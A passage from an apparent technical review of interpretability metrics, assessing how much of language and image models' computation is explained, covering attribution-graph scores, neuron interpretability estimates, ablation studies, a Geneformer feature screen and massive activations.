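| T | 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.48 |
| E1 | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| E2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output through features. Every path starts at a token or an error node, so the score is

$$\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.32+0.20}=0.48$$

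The completeness score considers one step at a time. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share that doesn't come from error nodes, and then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1:

$$\frac{0.48\times 1+0.80\times 0.6+1\times 0.8}{0.48+0.80+1}=\frac{1.76}{2.28}\approx 0.77$$

The same graph has a replacement score of 48% and a completeness score of 77%. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path, whereas completeness averages over the steps. In a simple chain where each node gets a share $c$ of its input from the previous node and the rest from errors, completeness is $c$ however long the chain is, but the replacement score after $n$ steps is $c^n$.

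Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement score between graphs with similar completeness. On one example prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from ordinary transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If the graphs were simple chains of those lengths, their replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so such a close match is partly luck.

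Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), but neither measures the percentage of the computation that people understand. Suppose nobody knows what F2 does. The scores stay at 0.48 and 0.77, because F2 is a feature whether or not it has a description. But every path from the token to the output runs through F2, so both scores would be zero if F2 counted as an error node.

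Some versions of the scores are stricter. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features that a user has put into a named group count towards the scores on Neuronpedia. Ameisen and colleagues treat the nodes they prune to make a graph readable as errors. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default version, which had 55 nodes. The graph that people study may therefore account for noticeably less than the full one.

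An attribution graph built with fixed attention weights also leaves out how the model computed those weights. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Induction heads do this by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copying it. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the heads attended to it. A graph could therefore have a perfect score and still omit the step that someone wanted to explain.

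The replacement model may also get the right answer in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned, so influence is a useful guide to what to test. In the replication that Lindsey and colleagues introduce, further training reduced the divergence between the predictions of GPT-2 and its replacement from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

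### The estimates for neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error, since they are parts of the original network. A researcher who could explain every neuron would leave no activity in the MLP layers unexplained. Most researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but some now think this was a mistake.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons in current language models are understandable. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that only 2% to 4% of neuron poles are not yet understood. About 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7%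 have two related jobs.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many newer models compute the activation as a product,

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two sets of weights, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron pushes the running vector in opposite directions in the two cases. Cammarata counts them separately.

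The 2023 project's figure of 1.7% interpretable and Cammarata's estimate, three years later, of 2–4% not understood can't be compared directly to measure progress. They concern different models, and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles. The 2023 project scored descriptions by how well they predicted activations, whereas Cammarata's estimate depends on judging what counts as a job. The 2023 result also depended on the measure, since only 0.3% of neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

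Some of the change also comes from a different view of which inputs belong together. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network might conclude that the neuron responds to unrelated things. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining apparent mixtures.

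In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

To find out how many of these neurons matter at once, the team set all but the most strongly active ones to zero for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations.

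Next, the team traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, each representing one way the neuron takes part in the computation. Texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

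AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, though. For a neuron that responds only to acids, the description "chemistry" is too broad, but it would still separate the neuron's passages from random text almost perfectly. A judge could also score 95% and be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the active passages and 5% of the others. It would correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495, so only 16% of its picks would activate the neuron.

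A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model predicted token by token from the description. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron:

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{predicted}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{ceiling}}}=0.73$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after repairing as much of the damage as this kind of test allows. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, the description would recover about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. This recovery is still much stronger evidence than a correlation with the neuron's activations, because the predicted values have to lower the loss when the network uses them.

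### Objections to the neuron estimates

Critics have questioned which activations count, which texts the researchers used and what they regard as one job.

The descriptions mainly cover strong activations. Goodfire replies that the model depends most on these, and that weak activations usually add related material. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In the samples Cammarata has examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations. Cammarata says these samples were fairly small.

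That reply is reasonable if the question is what a typical neuron does, but it is a less convincing reason to leave weak activations out of an estimate of how much of the model is explained. A 2.9% rise in loss isn't obviously negligible, because a rise of a few per cent can represent a lot of learning. In the small model that researchers split up with adversarial parameter decomposition, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to undoing almost three quarters of the training. Larger models may behave differently.

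The 92.2% figure also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any of its activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the test kept about 18% of active neurons, counting the shared expert. If the researchers had ranked all active neurons together, they would have needed to keep 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise.

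The same post applies this limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Google's Gemma 3 went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
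|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models are therefore sparser in percentage terms, but a full explanation of one prediction would have to include more neurons. Which trend matters depends on whether the goal is to understand a typical neuron or a whole prediction.

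The router may also make neurons look more specific than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, which may already be similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not hold there.

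testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts in the experiments. The post lists kinds of text on which the method might fail, including jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Goodfire's success in writing text that activates neurons very strongly is a partial answer, because it shows that the descriptions hold beyond the original sample. But text written to fit a description can't reveal that something completely different also activates the neuron. The scrambled malware request, where Anthropic's features failed, is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

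Deciding what counts as one function of a neuron is partly a matter of judgment. Cammarata agrees that the percentages depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on decisions such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, but thinks a single score matters less than why things share a neuron. Poor tools can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. An automated check found apparently unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, which was often just predicting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

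Judging a neuron by its outputs can also reduce the number of jobs it appears to have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes "John" more likely both when the subject is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output, so judged by its output it has one job. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure can't confirm Cammarata's estimate because it is a share of cases, not of neurons.

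*DUNE* (2026), however, examines a neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model that is active on both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its automated interpretability score was 0.93. Small models may have more neurons like this than large ones, but researchers haven't settled the question for large models either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) and a November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treat neurons as polysemantic.

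Comparisons between neurons and learned features have also given different results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons in their tests, which also covered automated interpretability. Most neurons in large models plausibly have strong activations that people can describe, but that wouldn't mean only 2% to 4% of what these models do is unexplained.

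### Why the percentages can't be compared

The published figures are percentages of different things. Four of the five below come from the same 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features:

| Unexplained | Percentage of what? |
|---|---|
| 2–4% | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, each counted once |
| 11.5% | MLP output, measured by reconstruction error |
| 20% | influence on each node in one graph, averaged by the node's importance |
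| 39% | influence on the output of the same graph |
| 50% | test prompts on which the most likely next token changed |

Nobody could say which of these is the model's true unexplained share. There is no formula for converting one into another, either.

Component counts depend on how finely researchers divide up the network, and they give a neuron that is active once in a million tokens the same weight as one that is active on every token.

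Measuring activity avoids this, but the result depends on which activity the researchers try to reconstruct. Der and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the average activity over a whole turn in a conversation, to find features for a reply's general character. Its error was 9.7% on these averages but 180% on individual tokens, where predicting zero every time would have been more accurate. An ordinary autoencoder had an error of 16.2% on individual tokens. Yet when the model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the turn-level features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the ordinary features identified only digits and numerical reasoning.

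Two reconstructions with the same error can lose different information. Suppose a layer's activity is $(1,0)$ on one text and $(0,1)$ on another. One autoencoder gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12)$, while another gives $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one active feature per text. A later layer that uses only the first number gets the correct value on both texts from the first autoencoder, but gets $\tfrac12$ instead of 1 on the first text from the second. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves the general point with a similar two-dimensional construction. The size of the error alone therefore can't show how much of a particular task is unexplained.

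Loss measures more directly how well the model does its job, but turning it into a percentage requires a baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and inserting an autoencoder at one layer raises it to 2.2. If setting that layer's activity to zero raises the loss to 10, the autoencoder has recovered 97.5% of the difference. If the baseline is instead the layer's average activity, and the loss there is 4, the autoencoder has recovered only 90%, even though the loss with the autoencoder is still 2.2. Bushnaq prefers to convert the rise in loss into an equivalent amount of training compute, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that working out this conversion for a given model is often quite hard.

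Loss also doesn't divide neatly between components. Components A and B, from the earlier example about closing brackets, could each do the job alone. Suppose A has an explanation and B doesn't. Removing only B doesn't increase the loss, which suggests that 0% of the behaviour is unexplained. But removing only A doesn't increase it either, which suggests that 0% is explained. If researchers instead measure how much of the behaviour each component preserves when the other is removed, A and B each account for 100%.

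Influence in a graph adds up to 100%, but only because the researchers scale it that way. Making every weight positive also hides cancellation. If one feature pushes an output up by 10 and another pushes it down by 10, each gets half of the influence, even though their combined effect is zero. The result also applies to only one prompt.

Converting Cammarata's 2–4% into a share of the model's performance therefore requires measuring how much those poles matter. They could have little effect, or the model could depend on them more than on the neurons that people understand.

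## Whether the important components are the unexplained ones

An explanation of all but a few of a model's components could still miss much of what the model does, if the model relies heavily on those few. Some researchers have tested whether easily understood neurons matter more than puzzling ones. Others have found a component that matters and then tried to explain it.

### Deleting "cat neurons"

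Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first well-known test in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They deleted neurons by setting their outputs to zero in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 collection, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the two larger networks, they treated each feature map (one detector applied at every position in the image) as a single neuron.

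They also scored each neuron on how strongly it favoured one class:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, while one that is equally active on every class scores 0.

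*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) reports that selective neurons, such as "cat neurons", are easier to interpret than confusing neurons but no more important. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, and nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

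A neuron with a low selectivity score can still be explained. A neuron that detects vertical edges is active on cats, chairs and lorries, so its score is near 0, yet "vertical edges" describes it well. Early layers of image classifiers have many detectors like this, and every class depends on them. This could be why the negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that the result may not hold for other properties of an image.

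Fixing feature maps at their average did more damage here than fixing them at zero, whereas Li and Janson later found that zero did more damage in GPT-2.

### Damage to a single class

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that the answer depends on how researchers measure importance. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a neuron that is most active on beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

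For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since with 200 test images per class, some class will do badly by luck. But luck wouldn't explain why the damaged classes match what the neuron responds to. For example, deleting a neuron that responds to waterfalls mainly hurt the classes waterfall, fountain and hot spring.

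Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective neurons damages overall accuracy less than removing confusing ones, but found that it damages the worst-hit class more. Selective neurons can therefore count as less important than confusing ones if importance is measured by the average damage across classes, and more important if it is measured by the maximum.

Redundancy makes single deletions even harder to interpret. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some neurons mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none, and that the network stored some features in several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity considered harmful* that another group confirmed the 2018 result for single neurons but, when it deleted neurons cumulatively, found evidence that selectivity is useful.

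### Training networks to be less selective

Deleting a neuron tests how much a finished network relies on it. It can't test whether the network needed to learn neurons of that kind at all. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training, by adding a term for average selectivity to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\times\text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. The term applied to every layer except the last, which has to be selective because it outputs the predicted class.

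In a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing class selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In one trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. The networks could have kept their selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons, which the index doesn't measure, but the researchers' checks suggest that this mostly didn't happen. Facebook AI (2020) compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it.

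Networks may learn selective neurons because these neurons help early in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network through training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell quickly over the next few passes in the early and middle layers. Deleting the selective neurons in these layers did the most damage during that early period. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network clearly less accurate, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

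In the early and middle layers, then, many selective neurons seem to be left over from an earlier stage of training. In the last group of layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, deleting selective neurons did more damage than deleting random ones.

A component can therefore be easy to describe partly because it belongs to a crude early solution. This is a reason not to treat the share of components with descriptions as the share of the computation that people understand. However, all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and having a favourite class is a much narrower standard than having a description that passes a test.

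### A screen of 4,065 features in a model of cells

A more direct test would rank components by importance and check which have explanations. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) comes close to this with Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Each token is a gene, and each input lists a cell's genes in order of activity.

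Kendiukhov had sparse autoencoders with 4,608 features for each layer. To annotate a feature, he took the 50 genes most closely associated with its direction and checked whether any known biological pathway was overrepresented among them. This gave 53.8% of the features in the screen an annotation. His companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), had traced only 30 features per layer, chosen because they had the best annotations. The new screen covered every feature at layer 5 that was active often enough to test:

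1. Set one of the 4,065 features to zero.
2. Run the rest of the network on 20 cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line.
3. Record how much every feature at layers 6, 11 and 17 changes in each cell.
4. Draw an edge from the deleted feature to each later feature that changes strongly and consistently enough.

The strength is

$$d=\frac{\text{average change across cells}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}$$

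and the consistency is the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as the average. An edge needs $|d|>0.5$ and a consistency above 0.7. If a later feature falls by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and falls in 16 of the 20 cells, then $d=-0.6$, the consistency is 0.8, and the pair gets an edge. The companion paper calls these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

Kendiukhov found 1,393,850 edges between features. The median feature had 284, the most connected had 2,138, and eight had none. Of the 20 features with the most edges, which he calls hubs, eight had no annotation, including those ranked third, sixth and seventh.

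The paper presents the total as a 27-fold increase over 52,116 edges from 30 features, but this comparison is unreliable. The companion paper attributes the 52,116 edges to 120 features in four layers, and its own per-layer counts add up to 164,872 edges.

### Eight out of twenty is not an excess

Eight of the 20 hub features lack an annotation, which is about what chance would produce, although Kendiukhov concludes that "unannotated hub features" dominate the map. Of all the features in the screen, 46.2% lack an annotation, so 20 picked at random would include about nine without one, and would include eight or more about 78% of the time.

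Twenty hubs are too few to detect a small excess of hubs without annotations. At least 14 would have to lack annotations for the probability of getting that many by chance to fall below 5%. The paper also compares the top 100 hubs with all features and finds no significant difference in the proportion that have annotations, which is better evidence that being a hub and having an annotation are roughly unrelated.

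The screen does support a criticism of the earlier method, that tracing only annotated features misses eight of the top 20 hubs, however strong their effects are. Biologists have the same problem when they study mainly well-known genes. This is a good reason to screen every component, but it isn't evidence that hubs are harder to explain than other features.

"Unannotated" is also a weak form of "unexplained" here. It means only that the feature's 50 genes didn't match a pathway in the databases, which may not include the concept the feature represents.

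### How many edges could chance produce?

Each of the 4,065 deleted features could have an edge to any of 4,608 features at three later layers:

$$4{,}065\times 3\times 4{,}608\approx 56.2\text{ million comparisons}$$

About 2.5% of them became edges. Deleting the same feature in the same cell twice gives the same result, so every change is real for that cell. The risk is that the changes in 20 cells might go in the same direction by chance, and wouldn't in other cells.

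With 20 cells, a consistency above 0.7 means that at least 15 cells agree. If the direction in each cell were as random as a coin toss, this would happen with probability

$$2\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx 0.041$$

That is about 2.3 million comparisons, more than the number of edges in the screen. The threshold on $d$ would eliminate some of them. If the changes also followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 1.8% of all comparisons, or roughly a million, would pass both tests.

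| Later layer | Edges in the screen | Edges if every direction were random |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 694,646 | about 340,000 |
| 11 | 443,381 | about 340,000 |
| 17 | 255,823 | about 340,000 |

The estimate in the last column is probably too high, since the screen found fewer edges than estimated at layer 17. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each gene, so many later features are inactive both before and after the deletion. Their change is exactly zero, so they can't pass the screen by chance.

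A comparison with the companion paper suggests that many of the screen's edges are real. The companion paper used 200 cells, and random directions would almost never agree in more than 70% of them. Its features had an average of 191 edges each to the next layer at layer 5 and 62 at layer 17. The averages in the 20-cell screen were similar, at 171 and 63. But the companion paper's features all had good annotations, and features without them might have fewer real edges and more accidental ones.

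Kendiukhov's methods include no shuffled control for the edges and no correction for the number of comparisons. On the estimate above, chance alone would give each deleted feature about 250 edges, far fewer than the twentieth hub's 1,327, but accidental edges could come in large groups because later features tend to change together. A simple control would reverse the sign of all the changes in a random half of the cells, count the edges again, and repeat this many times. Reversing whole cells would preserve the tendency of later features to change together.

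### Redundancy ratios of 0.74 and 0.59

Kendiukhov also deleted features in combination, using 200 cells each time. He chose eight sets of three features, seven from a single biological pathway and one that combined two pathways. For each set, he compared the joint effect on features at layer 17 with the sum of the separate effects:

$$R=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}$$

The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for sets of three. The screen credits the figure for pairs to the companion paper, but that paper lists paired deletions as unexplored. Still, the pairs within these eight sets gave similar values, from 0.72 to 0.78. Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as deep redundancy, meaning that the features' functions largely overlap. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

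However, values of $d$ don't add up even when the effects do. Suppose each of $n$ features changes a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the changes are independent and simply add together. Deleting all $n$ changes the later feature by $n$ on average, but the standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt n$. The joint value of $d$ is therefore $\sqrt n$, and the ratio is

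$$R=\frac{\sqrt n}{n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

This gives 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for sets of three when there is no redundancy. The reported values are 0.74 and 0.59. If $d$ divides by the spread of the changes, as the companion paper's procedure implies, the reported ratios are close to what independent features would produce.

Each set also contains features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If an earlier feature works by activating a later one, deleting the earlier feature also removes the later one's effect, so the sum counts that effect twice. Such features would be steps in a chain rather than substitutes for each other. Recomputing the ratio with average changes instead of $d$ would deal with the first problem but not this double counting.

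### Is a hub important?

The screen counts effects on other features but does not measure whether Geneformer gets worse at predicting genes. These two measures can differ a lot. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied language-model features that are active on only one word and its variants. Deleting one usually made the model less likely to produce that word. The effect was significantly larger than for comparable features in 178 of the 208 layers they tested.

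With one type of autoencoder on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, deleting a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's logit by 0.182 on average, compared with 0.006 in the first quarter. But deleting the early features disturbed later layers about 16 times as much as deleting the late ones. Whether early or late features rank as more important therefore depends on whether importance is measured by the effect on later layers or by the damage to the output.

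Part of this is unavoidable, since an early feature can affect more later layers. Kendiukhov's hubs all come from layer 5, so depth can't distort their ranking. But a hub's many effects could still cancel out before the output.

The autoencoder also affects which features become hubs. The companion paper repeated its tracing on the same model and 200 cells, but with autoencoders trained on several tissues instead of K562 cells alone. The top hubs changed from features for the Golgi apparatus (which sorts and packages proteins) and RNA methylation to features for histone modification and RNA processing. Cho and colleagues likewise found large differences between families of autoencoders in how easily the network made up for a deleted feature, although they tested the family with the most redundant features only on different language models from the others.

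A better test would measure each component's effect on the model's predictions, apply the same describer and pass mark to every component, and compare the share without a description at each level of importance. It would also have to compare components that are about equally active. A component that is often active can affect the average loss more, and it gives the describer more examples to learn from. Goodfire's finding that strong activations are easier to describe also suggests that activity helps the describer. Important components could therefore look better explained only because they are more active.

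### Massive activations and super weights

Some components drew attention because removing them severely damaged a model, long before anyone could explain what they did. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a few values in the running vector that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. These values appear in the same few dimensions whatever the text, and mostly on tokens with little meaning, such as the first token.

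Setting a few of the massive activations to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values left it almost unchanged. The model therefore depended on these activations, even though they carried almost no information about the text. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the tokens with massive activations. This adds nearly the same vector to a head's output every time, so the tokens act as a constant. To test this explanation, the researchers trained small models whose attention heads had a built-in constant, and massive activations didn't develop.

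In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced such values back to individual weights. Removing a single weight from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model made its output gibberish. This "super weight" sits in an early MLP layer and produces a massive activation, which the running vector carries through the later layers. When the researchers removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered only part of its lost performance, so the activation explains some but not all of the weight's importance.

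### Small groups of critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for small groups of neurons that cause a collapse when removed together. They added random noise to an input text and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. They then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

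Between 3 and 45 neurons were enough, depending on the model. In two small Llama models, the researchers also tested every combination of the four neurons that the search had found:

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, 1-billion model | Perplexity, 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Most damaging one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Most damaging two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Most damaging three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
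| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Testing neurons one at a time would show an increase of about 3% at most and would not reveal the collapse. Ranking neurons by their gradient also missed it in three models with about 70 billion parameters, where setting the top 1,000 neurons to zero raised perplexity only modestly.

Lost information alone cannot explain perplexities this large. The Llama 3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Without the four neurons, both models did worse than that, which means they confidently predicted the wrong tokens. Setting the neurons to zero probably gave the later layers inputs that never occurred in training, as setting massive activations to zero did.

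The next test would be to set the neurons to their average values. If the models recovered, these neurons would probably have the same explanation as massive activations. Most of them are where super weights are found, in the step where an MLP layer adds its output to the running vector.

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons they found are not merely outliers in size. Their stronger evidence is that removing neurons in order of activation size did much less damage. They also note that removing the critical neurons causes the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but a neuron can be unusually large at any precision. They suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly linked circuit, but don't specify what it computes, so this is not yet an explanation.

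### Neurons that regulate confidence

By contrast, some neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 and other models were puzzling because they seemed to do nothing. They wrote large vectors to the running vector but hardly favoured any token over another. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained them in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

The neurons write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. But the model rescales the running vector to a standard length before computing those scores. A large addition in one of these directions makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the rest of it, which reduces the differences between token scores.

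For example, suppose the model rescales the vector to length 3, the part that affects the scores already has length 3, and one token leads its only rival by 3 logits. The model gives that token a probability of 95%. If a neuron then adds 4 in a perpendicular direction that doesn't affect the scores, the vector's length becomes $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and rescaling it to 3 shrinks the part that affects the scores to 1.8. The lead falls to 1.8 logits, which lowers the token's probability to 86% but leaves it ahead.

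To test this account, the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed while they changed the neuron's activity. Most of the neuron's effect on the output disappeared, as expected if the effect depends on rescaling. A describer that checked only for a shared topic in the passages that activate the neuron, or only for tokens that the neuron directly promotes, would probably have missed this mechanism.

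### Features that are active almost everywhere

Dense autoencoder features have a similar history. They have no obvious topic, and researchers suspected that they came from a flaw in the autoencoder until Sun and Stolfo's retraining experiment gave strong evidence that the features' directions come from the language model.

Sun and Stolfo also noticed that many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. Since feature strengths can't be negative, the autoencoder needs one feature for each sign. The quantity has some value at every token, so one of the two is nearly always active.

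The researchers could then look for quantities instead of topics, such as a token's position in the sentence or paragraph. The dense features that affect the model's confidence lie in directions that the final conversion almost ignores. They work much like the neurons in GPT-2, and the explanation of those neurons helped to explain these features.

### What these successes say about the components that remain

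In all of these cases, researchers needed more than a list of passages. They had to replace a value with its average, restore an activation, hold a rescaling factor fixed or retrain a model. An automated describer that only reads text would have left most of these components unexplained. Some components that are unexplained now will therefore probably turn out to have simple mechanical roles, such as supplying a constant or adjusting confidence.

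It is much harder to judge how many will do so, because people mainly hear about an unexplained component after someone has explained it. Four successes would produce the same four well-known papers whether researchers had tried to explain five important components or 100, and the failures might not appear anywhere.

The solved cases are also unusual. Massive activations and super weights attracted attention because removing them has a very large effect on every kind of text. Removing a component that matters only for a rare kind of request has no such effect in an ordinary screen, so researchers have had less reason to look for an explanation of it. The finding that massive activations and super weights do housekeeping is therefore very weak evidence that these less noticeable components do too.

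## Which unexplained components to study first

A screen can return far more unexplained components than anyone has time to study. In Kendiukhov's screen of one layer of Geneformer, about 1,880 features had no annotation. Studying one per working day would take a researcher more than seven years. AI agents are faster, but even at only $10 of computing per component, studying a million features would cost $10 million. Teams therefore have to rank components by something they can measure with little time or computing, and study the highest-ranked ones first.

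### What each ranking misses

Ranking components by the size of their effect, the obvious criterion, tends to put first the components that every text needs. These may only do housekeeping, as massive activations do. Redundant and rarely needed components come last. Biologists have the same problem. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that always picks the genes with the most hits in past CRISPR screens. The rule found 2.87 times as many hits as random picking, but 99% of those hits were common-essential genes, which most kinds of human cell need regardless of what the experiment is studying.

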